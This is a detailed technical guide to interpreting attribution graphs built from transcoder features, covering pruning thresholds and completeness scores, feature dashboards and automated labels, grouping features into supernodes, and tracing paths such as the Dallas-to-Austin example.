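Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. The next step, to 0.8, removes 82 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.13. The last step removes 28 nodes and reduces it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node as the first step. On this prompt, 0.9 looks better than the default for anyone willing to read 137 nodes, but this is only one short prompt.

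Most of the typical 500-fold reduction in edges comes from the tenfold reduction in nodes. Removing a node also removes every edge connected to it, so keeping one node in ten keeps about one edge in a hundred, if the remaining nodes are as densely connected as the others. The edge threshold then removes roughly four-fifths of the remaining edges.

These factors depend on the model and on how the software builds the graph, so a threshold of 0.8 does not guarantee a readable graph. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the same two thresholds to graphs of the image generator FLUX.1. Their graphs shrank by a factor of only 2.4 in nodes and 10 in edges, to about 400 nodes and 30,000 to 40,000 edges. One probable reason is that they had already merged all copies of a feature at different positions in the picture, which cut a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to fewer than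 1,000. They also exempt error nodes from pruning and rank image nodes separately from text nodes, so that neither group can crowd out the other.

The original algorithm ranks error nodes together with features. If the transcoders handle a prompt badly, several error nodes may be very influential, and these can take up much of the 80% without explaining anything. Raising the threshold then brings in more features, but it can't reduce the errors.

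Training transcoders with a stronger penalty on activations also produces smaller graphs, because fewer features are active. Lindsey and colleagues pruned GPT-2 graphs from transcoders of varying sparsity and found that, for a given final size, combining sparser transcoders with pruning gave the best replacement scores. They recommend transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the pruned graph should contain. A user who regularly has to discard 98% of the nodes to get a readable graph should probably look for sparser transcoders before lowering the threshold further.

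### Building only part of the graph

The adaptive method that Ameisen and colleagues use for long prompts applies the influence calculation while the graph is still growing:

1. The software computes all edges into the output tokens.
2. It estimates the influence of every node found so far, treating nodes whose own inputs it hasn't computed as errors.
3. It computes the inputs of the few most influential of these nodes.
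4. It repeats the last two steps until it has explored a set number of nodes.

Mazur and colleagues use a similar procedure but start from one feature of interest instead of an output token. The image part of FLUX.1 alone has 1,024 positions, so exploring every active feature would be infeasible. They therefore stop after at most 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100. They also ignore edges below a fixed weight while building the graph.

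Stopping early acts as a hidden threshold that the slider can't undo. The estimates in the second step also depend on which nodes the software has explored so far. A feature that acts mainly through unexplored nodes will look unimportant, and the software may run out of budget before correcting the estimate.

To make this loss visible, Mazur and colleagues collect the effects of unexplored features in "truncation-error" nodes, separate from transcoder errors. If truncation errors supply much of an important node's input, the user can reduce them by running the procedure for longer, whereas reducing transcoder errors requires better transcoders. Ordinary circuit graphs would benefit from the same distinction. Lindsey and colleagues list how well any of this works for contexts of thousands of tokens as an open question, and it is still unresolved.

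### What a small subgraph reproduces

Completeness measures where each node's input came from, using the activations from the full run. A stricter test is to remove everything outside the subgraph, rerun the model and check whether it gives the same answer.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* with ten language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. The nodes in their graphs are the model's token vectors at each depth, not transcoder features. The edges are the operations that update these vectors: MLPs, residual connections, and what each attention head moves from one token to another. For a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 6,300 nodes and five million edges.

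Their method, s-Trace, starts at the last token in the last layer and works backwards. It scores each edge by the size of the vector it carries, relative to everything else entering the same node. At each step it adds the highest-scoring edge available, until it has s edges. The researchers then set all other edges to zero and compare the model's output probabilities with the originals.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1% of the edges, the subgraph recovered between 40% and 60% of the total probability, and recovering more than 60% took roughly ten times as many edges. In the 100-token example, 0.1% is about 5,000 edges and 1% is about 50,000. Small subgraphs can reproduce a model's top answer, but not its full range of alternatives or their probabilities.

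Even the top answer is weaker evidence than it seems. At 0.1%, about 80% of the edges were in the early and early-middle layers, and much of the subgraph was the same from one passage to the next. Smaller subgraphs also did better when the predicted word was common. A subgraph of this size may therefore consist largely of general-purpose machinery, with little prompt-specific reasoning. Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1% as a rule of thumb for the smallest circuit worth considering. Their edges are model operations, so this figure doesn't translate into a slider setting. Their method also ranks edges by size without testing their effects, and a better ranking might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well.

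A similar test with transcoder features gave less encouraging results. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, kept only the 50, 100 or 200 most important feature nodes on each prompt of the indirect-object task. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived:

faithfulness = (d_kept − d_corrupted) / (d_full − d_corrupted)

Here d is the logit difference between the two candidate names, measured with only the kept features, on the fully corrupted baseline, and in the intact model. A score of 1 means that the kept features fully restore the preference. With their best selection method, 50 features scored 0.30 on average in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in Gemma-2 2B. With 200 features, the scores were 0.43 and 0.55, and the Gemma results varied widely between prompts. They selected features by comparing clean and corrupted prompts, so this doesn't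 directly test influence pruning, but it suggests that a graph of 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70 may fall well short of producing the answer by itself.

Part of the problem is that any ranking scores features one at a time. For features just below their cut-off, Chen and colleagues measured how much more each one and an already selected feature contributed together than separately. Some weak features mattered mainly in combination. Giving these a bonus in the ranking raised the faithfulness of 50 features from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama and from 0.29 to 0.34 in Gemma, but it made no difference with 200 features. The features just below a strict cut-off are therefore worth checking, though adding them recovers only a little of the missing faithfulness.

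### Choosing a threshold

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. Other researchers use different values. Hanna and colleagues use an edge threshold of 0.95 in their code example, but the finished graphs they link to on Neuronpedia open at a node threshold of 0.6 for the Dallas prompt and 0.7 for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* has a higher default threshold of 0.95, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700. Its pipeline groups features automatically, so it can handle a larger graph than a person would want to read.

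The scores of the unpruned graph are worth checking first, because pruning can only hide more of the explanation. If most of the influence comes from error nodes, a different set of transcoders or a different prompt will help more than any threshold. If the scores are acceptable, a low threshold such as 0.6 or 0.7 helps the user find the main route to the answer. The user can then raise it to 0.8 and 0.9 to see what else appears. A higher threshold is probably needed when the model is unsure or the answer is a rare word, since Kervadec and colleagues found that such predictions use more of the network.

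The right setting also depends on the claim. A sparse graph is enough as a starting point for showing that a path through Texas exists. To claim that there is no direct path from Dallas to Austin, the user has to check the saved table, since an edge may be missing from the screen only because it fell below the cut-off. The user also has to check the table when comparing two prompts, because a feature may rank just above the cut-off in one graph and just below it in the other, although its influence is almost the same in both.

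The easiest sign of a bad threshold to spot is a broken chain, where an important feature in a middle layer has few or no visible inputs, or a path stops well before it reaches the prompt. Per-layer transcoders are especially prone to this because they produce long chains of repeated features, and losing one link cuts off everything before it. Chains also tend to break where several features share a role. In another acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues found six features that promote a word starting with D, but only one that promotes an A in second place. If six features represent one concept and each has an influence of 0.1, all six rank below a single feature with an influence of 0.3, even though their combined influence is twice as large. Temporarily raising the threshold will show whether the missing link is such a group. If the gap remains in the full graph, the cause is probably an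 error node.

Missing inhibition is harder to notice, because a graph that shows only features promoting the answer still looks sensible. Many small negative edges can add up to a strong effect even when each one falls below the cut-off. If a feature's visible inputs add up to much more than its actual input, pruning has probably removed negative edges. The user can check this in the saved table, which still contains the signed edges. The graph includes only active features, so no threshold will reveal a feature that others have silenced completely.

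The most serious sign is an explanation that changes when the slider moves. New nodes at a higher threshold should mostly add detail to the existing paths, such as further features for Texas or for capitals. If they introduce a second route to the answer, as F2 does in the worked example, the first explanation was incomplete. If they mostly inhibit the features on the main path, it may be wrong. An explanation that holds from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth testing on the original model, but one that appears only at 0.8 may be an artifact of the cut-off. Anyone publishing a graph should therefore give both thresholds and the graph's completeness score.

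## Working out what each feature means

A pruned graph shows which features mattered on a prompt but not what they represent. To find out, the user opens each feature's dashboard, a set of panels with evidence about when the feature fires and what it does. Ameisen and colleagues found input and output features easiest to label. Input features fire on particular tokens and are common in early layers, while output features promote particular next tokens and are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, and labelling them can require every panel.

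### The panels of a dashboard

The largest panel shows the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, with each token shaded by activation. These texts are often enough to interpret an input feature. If the shaded token is "digital" in every text, the feature responds to that word. For an output feature, the shaded tokens may have nothing in common, and the pattern is in what comes next, so it helps to read one token past the shading.

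The examples come from a fixed sample of text. Neuronpedia's dashboard for one Gemma-2 2B transcoder feature draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature for something rare may have few good examples in a sample of that size, and it may look narrower than it is if the sample contains only one of the contexts in which it fires.

Further examples show the feature at weaker activations, down towards zero. In the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that fires on "Michael Jordan" but more strongly on "synergy". Someone who read only the strongest examples would probably label it "synergy" and wonder why it was in the graph. The weaker examples matter most when the feature's activation on the user's prompt is well below its maximum.

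Another panel lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The software gets these lists by comparing the feature's decoder vector with the model's output weights, so they cover only the feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later features. They are therefore the best evidence for many output features but weaker evidence for features in the middle layers. The sizes of the scores also matter. For one feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2 9B, Neuronpedia lists variants of "plot" as promoted, with scores of 1.5 to 2.1. The suppressed tokens are unrelated fragments from several languages, with scores no stronger than −0.41, and are probably noise.

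The last kind of evidence is the list of connected features, which the graph viewer shows for the selected node. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a preliminary example of why this list matters. Two features with similar example texts fired on the word "green" in the question "What is the color of grass?", and both promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The first fed features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second mostly fed features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

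To find these connections, they looked beyond a single prompt and ranked each feature's targets by

TWERA(i→j) = V(i, j) · E[a_i · a_j] / E[a_j]

where V(i, j) is the fixed weight from feature i to feature j, a_i and a_j are their activations, and E is an average over a large body of text. The second factor is the source's average activation when the target is active, so pairs that never fire together drop out. This removes much of the interference that clutters the raw weights, although Ameisen and colleagues warn that the measure relies heavily on which features fire together and handles inhibition poorly.

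Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify it. The score was the rank of the correct feature, scaled so that 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the strongest example texts, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the promoted tokens improved the score to 0.446, and adding the connected features as well improved it to 0.355. The researchers chose these features because they looked alike, so most features should be easier to tell apart. But similar features often occur together in a graph, and the example texts may not be enough to distinguish them.

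Attention features need a slightly different dashboard. Lin and colleagues built one where pointing at a strongly activating token shows the attention pattern behind the activation.

### How software writes the labels

Reading all these panels for every node is slow, so public tools show a short label written by a language model. Neuronpedia's older method, which follows work at OpenAI, is to give a language model example texts with each token's activation and ask what the texts have in common. This suits input features but often fails for output features, because the evidence is mostly about the tokens where the feature fires, not the ones it predicts.

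In June 2025 Lin introduced a method for labeling these "say X" features. Besides the strongest activating tokens, the language model that writes the label also receives the tokens that come immediately after them and the output tokens that the feature promotes most. If the following tokens share a pattern, the label takes the form "say [pattern]". For one feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, the old method produced "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the label. The new method produced "say 8", because every following token was "8". The promoted tokens were unrelated to 8, so this label came from the following tokens alone.

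The prompt also asks for very short labels, which fit better in a crowded graph. Lin acknowledges that the method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts because it relies more on lists of tokens than on full passages, though he had not yet found an example. The labels can also be ambiguous. Another feature was labeled "cities" because it promotes tokens that are names of cities, but a reader could easily assume that it fires on cities.

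Neuronpedia lists the method and model used to write each label, and both are worth checking. Lin ran the new method only on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2 2B transcoders, so labels in the earlier layers of the same graph may come from another method. For one feature in layer 25, the old method's label is "time-related words and prepositions" and the new one's is "during", although the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote both. A sparse autoencoder feature on Neuronpedia has three labels: one for the word "during" in various contexts, one for "during" followed by "the", and one for "during specific periods or events". These lead to different predictions, since the phrase "during a storm" fits the first label but not the second.

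General-purpose labellers can also produce labels that are too vague for specialised models. For a small model trained only on Python code, Lin and colleagues kept getting labels such as "snippets of code". They wrote a labeller for Python, which produced labels like "for loop and its iterable".

### How accurate the labels are

Researchers score a label by using it to make predictions. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes three kinds of test. In a generation test, a language model writes new texts from the label alone, and researchers check whether they activate the feature, which penalises labels that are too broad. In a discrimination test, a language model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature, and labels that are too narrow score poorly. A faithfulness test checks whether the label matches what the model being studied writes when someone steers the feature.

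Using a language model as the judge seems to introduce little error. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with three human annotators on 97.3% of predictions for 30 features. The choice of test texts is a bigger problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the sample, the label will probably be "Tom", and it will get a perfect score on that sample. In an informal check, about half of the paper's labels were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

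He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, ran a generation test on Neuronpedia's labels for sparse autoencoder features. They used the criterion from *SAGE* (2025), under which a text succeeds if it activates the feature at more than half the maximum in that feature's ten strongest examples. The table gives the percentage of successful texts at two layers of each model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the default labels. The last column shows results for a model that He and colleagues trained to describe a feature directly from its vector, rewarding descriptions that made the feature fire.

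| Model | Default labels | GPT-5 labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 21.0 / 27.8 | 38.9 / 49.3 | 40.0 / 49.4 | 46.1 / 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 33.9 / 27.9 | 54.5 / 46.7 | 55.7 / 49.7 | 58.4 / 52.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 37.6 / 16.2 | 35.3 / 18.6 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 53.6 / 26.6 |

On the two smaller models, a stronger labeller raised the success rate by more than half, so relabelling the important nodes is an easy improvement. Many of the failures are probably labels that are true but too broad. One default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a snippet about HTML written to fit it did not activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label mentioned the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart activated the feature strongly. These figures don't apply directly to circuit graphs, which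 use transcoder features and, in some layers, Lin's newer labels.

Expert judgments are not more reassuring. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers assessed labels for all 16,384 features of one autoencoder for Gemma-2 9B. Across their sessions, 45% to 51% of the features were rated as well explained. These figures are rough because each researcher gave only about a hundred features a final verdict by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Compared with a more careful reference set, the hand judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

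In all three sessions, the main cause of failure was features that fire on texts with no discernible pattern. A better labeller can't fix those, and high scores don't reliably rule them out. When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers with fixed cut-offs on automated scores, the procedure accepted 58% of the patternless features as having good explanations.

Even an accurate label may describe only half of what a feature does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an AI agent to write separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes. They scored the first description by

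S = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)

where Act is the share of texts matching the description that activate the feature, and Bnd is the share of near misses that don't. A description that covers everything but rejects only a fifth of near misses scores 0.33. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both ends, the two meanings differed in 70.7%. One feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection. These were again autoencoder features. The difference is probably at least as common with transcoders, because they imitate a step of computation.

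The agent revised its descriptions after each round of tests, which raised the average score for activating inputs from 82.1% to 91.4%. It used about 758,000 tokens per feature, so describing 50 features would take around 38 million. That may be worthwhile for the few features that an explanation depends on.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Automated labels have improved since then, but none of these studies compares them with human labels on transcoder features, so it is unclear whether human labels are still more reliable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still labels its transcoder features by hand and often checks the labels by intervention. Human labels can also be wrong, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they studied addition.

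### Checking labels with addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Addition is unusual because a researcher can test a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues drew extra plots for addition that cover all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. One kind, the operand plot, shows a feature's activity on a grid with a on one axis and b on the other. It completely describes the feature's behaviour on these prompts.

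The shapes are easy to interpret:

| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| A single horizontal or vertical line | One particular number as an operand |
| A broad diagonal band | An approximate sum, such as "around 92" |
| Thin parallel diagonals, ten apart | The last digit of the sum |
| A regular grid of dots | A particular pair of last digits |

The plots exposed many mistakes in labels that the researchers had written from ordinary example texts. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The researchers had labeled it "the sum ends in 5" because the numbers after the places where it fired in the texts ended in 5. Such sums always end in 5, so the texts fit both labels. The plots distinguish them, because an ideal "sum ends in 5" feature would fire on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, including 32+43, whereas a "6 + 9" feature would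 fire on at most 200.

The mistake matters because it hides a step of the calculation. Suppose a feature at the equals sign received its input directly from the two numbers. Its total input f would be one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, which means that

f(36, 59) + f(32, 43) = f(36, 43) + f(32, 59)

If the feature fires whenever its input is positive, and it fires on both sums on the left, at least one term on the right must be positive too. But 36+43 is 79 and 32+59 is 91, and neither ends in 5, so no feature can detect "the sum ends in 5" in one step. The model needs intermediate features that each handle one combination of digits, like entries in a lookup table, such as the "6 + 9" feature. If that feature were mislabeled, the last digit of the answer would seem to appear in the graph without any calculation.

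Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to distinguish features that track the sum at different levels of precision. In other cases they couldn't tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or those inputs were just common in the sample texts. They expect such errors to be worse for a behavior like refusal, where dozens of features may differ by degrees and nobody can list every input. For a narrow task with a regular structure, such as dates or units of measurement, a similar plot is probably worth making.

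### One label, many features

A short label can also suggest that a model has a single feature for a concept. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and features were more specialised in larger transcoders.

Feature splitting occurs when a transcoder divides one concept among several narrower features. Each feature may have a sensible meaning, such as one kind of context where "during" fits, but the user often wants the broader concept. A smaller transcoder would split concepts less but also capture less of the model's computation, so users usually group the related features by hand.

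The division between features is sometimes arbitrary. In a related problem called feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. Each label looked reasonable by itself, and the expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two features.

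A label like "say during" is therefore best read as "promotes 'during' in some contexts". If that node is missing from another prompt's graph, the model may still be using the same mechanism through a different "during" feature. Two nodes with the same label may also have different functions, as the two "green" features did, so it isn't safe to treat them as duplicates without checking their connections.

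It also helps to read the example texts before the label. In Kim and colleagues' study, the one expert who started with summaries of the automated labels later had to reverse three judgments, while the two who started with the texts did not have this problem. If an explanation depends on a particular feature, the user can test its label by writing new texts that fit it and running them through the model. For a "say during" feature, these would be more sentences that the model completes with "during". If the feature activates on only half of them, the label needs to specify the contexts in which it activates.

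## Following paths and grouping features

A label describes only one node, so to explain a model's answer, the user has to follow edges from node to node, keep the nodes that matter and decide which of them do the same job. The user makes most of these choices by hand, and the result is a diagram small enough to take in at once.

### The layout and the routine

The viewer arranges the graph as a grid, with a column for each token of the prompt, in reading order, and a row for each layer. The input tokens are at the bottom, and the candidate next tokens are at the top of the last column. Every edge leads upwards, either within its column or to the right, so readers trace an answer back to the prompt by moving down and to the left.

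With the controls that Hanna and colleagues describe for circuit-tracer, a trace usually goes like this:

1. The user clicks the output token. A side pane lists the nodes that affect it most, sorted by edge weight.
2. The user clicks one of these inputs, reads its dashboard and decides whether it belongs in the explanation.
3. Ctrl+click (Cmd+click on a Mac) pins the node, which adds it to the subgraph pane. The user can also give it a new label.
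4. The user looks at the inputs of the pinned node and continues backwards until the path reaches the prompt.
5. The user goes back to the inputs skipped so far and follows the important ones in the same way.
6. Holding G and clicking pinned nodes merges them into a supernode, which the user then names.

The user can then save the subgraph or share its link. Users rarely follow these steps in order. A feature often makes sense only once they have seen what it feeds into, so they revise labels and groups as they work. The blog post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes the usual practice as grouping features by intuition and then refining the groups by trial and error.

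### From thousands of nodes to twelve boxes

Hanna and colleagues link to a finished Gemma-2 2B graph on Neuronpedia for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The link records the pinned nodes and groups, so anyone can reconstruct what the annotators chose. They say they used cross-layer transcoders for this prompt, but Neuronpedia lists the graph under a per-layer transcoder set with about 16,000 features per layer, and the pinned features' index numbers fit that set.

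Published descriptions of this graph cover only the pruned version, so its full size can only be estimated. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used the same model with per-layer transcoders and report about 585 features per graph at a node threshold of 0.7. Since pruning typically removes 90% of nodes, the full graphs probably have several thousand features.

| Stage | What is left |
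|---|---|
| Full graph | Probably several thousand nodes |
| Pruned at 0.7 | About 585 features (typical for this model) |
| Pruned at 0.4 | 42 features (same prompt without "Fact:") |
| Pinned by hand | 26 nodes: 22 features, 3 input tokens, 1 output token |
| Grouped | 12 boxes: 5 supernodes and 7 single nodes |

The annotators worked at a threshold of 0.6, so they chose from more than 42 features and probably fewer than 585. The number of features also depends on the type of transcoder. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made a cross-layer graph of the Dallas prompt that still had 1,182 features at their threshold.

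The pinned features sit on only four of the prompt's tokens:

| Box | Token | Layers | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | capital | 1–15 | 5 |
| "state" | state | 0–6 | 2 |
| "Texas" | Dallas | 4–20 | 6 |
| "preposition followed by place name" | is | 18–19 | 2 |
| "capital cities / say a capital city" | is | 7–21 | 4 |
| Three single features | is | 18, 20, 23 | 3 |

A trace starts at "Austin", at the top of the last column. The highest pinned feature below it is in layer 23 and probably promotes "Austin" itself. The features for naming a capital city are further down in the same column. Lin's labelling method calls one of them, feature 5943 of layer 21, "cities". The trace then branches left to the "capital" features and the "Texas" features, and both branches end at tokens of the prompt. Read upwards, the diagram has the same two main paths as the Claude 3.5 Haiku graph, one through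 Texas and one through naming a capital. Steering the finished supernodes supports this interpretation.

Grouping features can hide steps in a circuit. Feature 15589 of layer 20, for example, is active on both "Dallas" and "is". The annotators put the "Dallas" copy in the "Texas" box and left the "is" copy on its own, so the diagram still shows that the model has the state available at the position where it must answer. Putting both copies in the box would hide that step.

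The diagram includes only some of the graph's features. Birardi and Paulo scored it by counting only influence through grouped features, and found a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Less than a third of the prompt's influence on the output therefore runs entirely through the named groups. The rest passes through features that the annotators left out or didn't group, or comes from errors.

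### What the user decides when grouping

Ameisen and colleagues group features that share a property relevant to the prompt. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in a different case or context. For an acronym, the only relevant fact is that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they form one supernode. In a text about digital cameras, the same three features might need separate supernodes.

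Features can be similar in the contexts where they fire, the tokens they promote, or the edges they have. Ameisen and colleagues group features by whichever similarity matters for the claim they are making. They also generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. Some of their groups are quite loose. In the Michael Jordan graph, one supernode combines features for "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that fire on both the name and unrelated concepts.

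How broad a group should be also depends on the question. For the Dallas prompt, Patel and colleagues suggest merging features for neighbouring southern states while keeping Texas separate, because only Texas is a step towards the answer. A prompt about the culture of the American South might need the opposite grouping.

Annotators also decide whether to group copies of a feature that appear at different tokens, and the same annotators don't always decide the same way. In the Dallas graph, they kept the two copies of the Texas feature separate. In their graph for the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", a "basketball" group contains one feature twice, once from the name and once from the end of the prompt. This grouping is reasonable if the claim is only that the model separates the sport from the language, but it hides when the sport reaches the final token. The same graph has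 a supernode of 13 features for Spanish or non-English text, while two of the Dallas supernodes have only two each. Across 15 graphs annotated by people, Patel and colleagues counted an average of 33.7 grouped features in 6.6 groups.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar edges, but found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. Newer methods do better, but *ADAG* still produced many groups that hardly affected the answer in its own Dallas graph. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure the quality of their manual groups and left readers to judge them. Two careful people could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph, and a shared link doesn't record which branches the annotator looked at and rejected.

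### Edges between supernodes

When the user groups nodes, the viewer has to replace many edges with one. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge from a supernode S to a supernode T as

W(S→T) = Σ_t e(t) · [Σ_s A(t, s)] / Σ_t e(t)

where t runs over the nodes in T and s over the nodes in S. As in the pruning calculation, A(t, s) is the share of t's input that comes directly from s. The factor e(t) is the share of t's input that comes from outside T. In words, the formula adds up what each member of T receives from S, then averages over the members of T, giving more weight to those that depend more on the outside.

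The weighting matters because members of a supernode often activate each other. Suppose that a "Texas" supernode has two features. The earlier one gets all its input from outside the group, including 60% from "Dallas". The later one gets 75% of its input from the earlier Texas feature and 25% from outside, including 10% from "Dallas". A plain average of the two Dallas shares would be 0.35. The formula gives

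(1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.5

This is more accurate, since the later feature mostly repeats a signal that came from "Dallas". Without the weighting, every repeating feature the user adds to the box would make its real source look weaker.

The formula adds over sources but averages over targets, so a supernode's outgoing edge tends to get thicker as the user adds features. In the acronym graph, this favours the six-feature group for the letter D over the single feature for A. Ameisen and colleagues found that the strength of a group's outgoing edges depends on the number of features as well as on their individual edges. A thick arrow may therefore mean that a concept matters a lot, or that the transcoder split it into many features and the user found them all.

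### Path length and the replacement model

How long a trace takes depends partly on how many steps separate the prompt from the answer. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much of the tokens' influence arrives within n steps:

P(n) = Σ_e (A + A² + … + Aⁿ)(L, e)

where L is the output and e runs over the input tokens. The difference P(n) − P(n−1) is the influence of paths with exactly n steps. Dividing it by the total influence of the tokens gives the weight for each length in the average. In the small graph used earlier to explain pruning, paths of two steps carry 85% of the influence and one path of three steps carries 15%, so the average length is 2.15.

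The averages mentioned earlier were 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The extra 1.4 steps can add many routes because the user has to choose which input to follow at each step. If each node had five inputs worth following, 2.3 steps would give about 40 routes and 3.7 steps almost 390. Paths in real graphs often rejoin, so the actual difference is probably smaller, but each extra step also adds more dashboards to read.

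Much of the extra length is repetition. Ameisen and colleagues point out that in many models the residual stream grows with depth, so a signal becomes relatively weaker in later layers unless the model keeps amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time the signal is amplified. This explains the seven-step Copenhagen chain in the Zagreb analogy, which a cross-layer transcoder collapses into the first layer.

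The shorter path may not match the model's computation, though. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of these steps. If they also occur in the original model, the cross-layer graph has the right concepts but the wrong mechanism, and it would mislead users about when the model arrives at Denmark.

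Grouping by hand can shorten a per-layer graph in a similar way. The six "Texas" features in the Dallas diagram are all on the same token, in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20, and are probably in part such a chain. Merging them turns several steps into one box, which the user can ungroup to see the separate features again. A cross-layer transcoder makes this simplification during training. This makes it easier to trace with, but per-layer transcoders are better when the order of the steps is part of the claim.

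### Long prompts

The grid works well for the Dallas prompt, which has 11 columns including the start marker. With 60 tokens in the same width, each column is less than a fifth as wide. Neuronpedia's "Expand" switch, which Lin introduced in August 2025 for prompts of more than 16 tokens, relieves the crowding. Switching it off restores the overview.

Scrolling makes nodes easier to select but paths harder to see. An edge from the beginning of a long prompt to its last token may start off screen, so the user has to follow it through the list of connections. Lin called the switch a first step and said that Neuronpedia would find ways to compact parts of a prompt. Lin and colleagues did not announce a control for this in the site's April 2026 update, and the update's attention features put a second kind of node on the same grid.

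Anthropic's researchers have a more complete version of the viewer than the one they released. According to Ameisen and colleagues, users can rearrange its panels in a grid, which helps it show anywhere from dozens to thousands of features. They suggest that others rebuild some of the tools missing from the released version.

Another remedy is to remove the columns by merging copies of a feature, as Mazur and colleagues do. This suits an image generator, where neighbouring patches often show the same thing. It suits language models less well because a feature's position is often part of the explanation. In the Dallas graph, merging would combine the Texas feature on "Dallas" with its copy on "is".

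For now, the subgraph pane is probably the best place to work on a long prompt. It shows only pinned nodes, so its size depends on how many the user has chosen, not the number of tokens. The user still has to find those nodes in the crowded grid. A lower pruning threshold makes this easier but may hide some of them.

### Signs of a bad trace

A diagram with a single chain from prompt to answer is suspect, because the user has often followed only the strongest edge at each step. The acronym graph has three main paths, one for each word that contributes a letter. For 36+59, one path computes the last digit while two others estimate the size of the sum, and the strongest path alone wouldn't explain the answer. The strongest edge may also be weak in absolute terms. If each edge in a chain of three supplies 20% of its target's input, the chain carries 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the influence on the output.

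Users may be tempted to stop exploring a graph once they find a familiar explanation. Someone who expects to find the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a Gemma-2 2B graph will find them. But on a reworded version of the prompt, Lindsey and colleagues also found "shortcut" paths that lead straight from Dallas to Austin. Users can catch missed paths by returning to the output node and checking how much of its input comes from pinned nodes.

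A trace with only positive edges shows what supported the answer but not what ruled out the alternatives. It would miss the path that lowers football in the Michael Jordan graph, for example. Michael Kenney found a similar pattern with the circuit-motifs program, which he describes in *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*. He traced loops in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. In one circuit, these loops formed a series of stages, and in one stage, possible outputs competed through inhibitory edges. Inhibitory edges are at the bottom of an input list sorted from most positive to most negative, so it helps to read the list from both ends.

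Opposite effects are harder to spot once features are grouped. If one member of a supernode adds 3 to a later node and another subtracts 3, the two cancel in a combined edge that keeps the signs, and the group seems to have no effect on that node. If the edge uses absolute values instead, the group seems to have a strong effect with no clear direction. Before merging two features, users should compare their outgoing edges, especially those to the answer and its main competitors.

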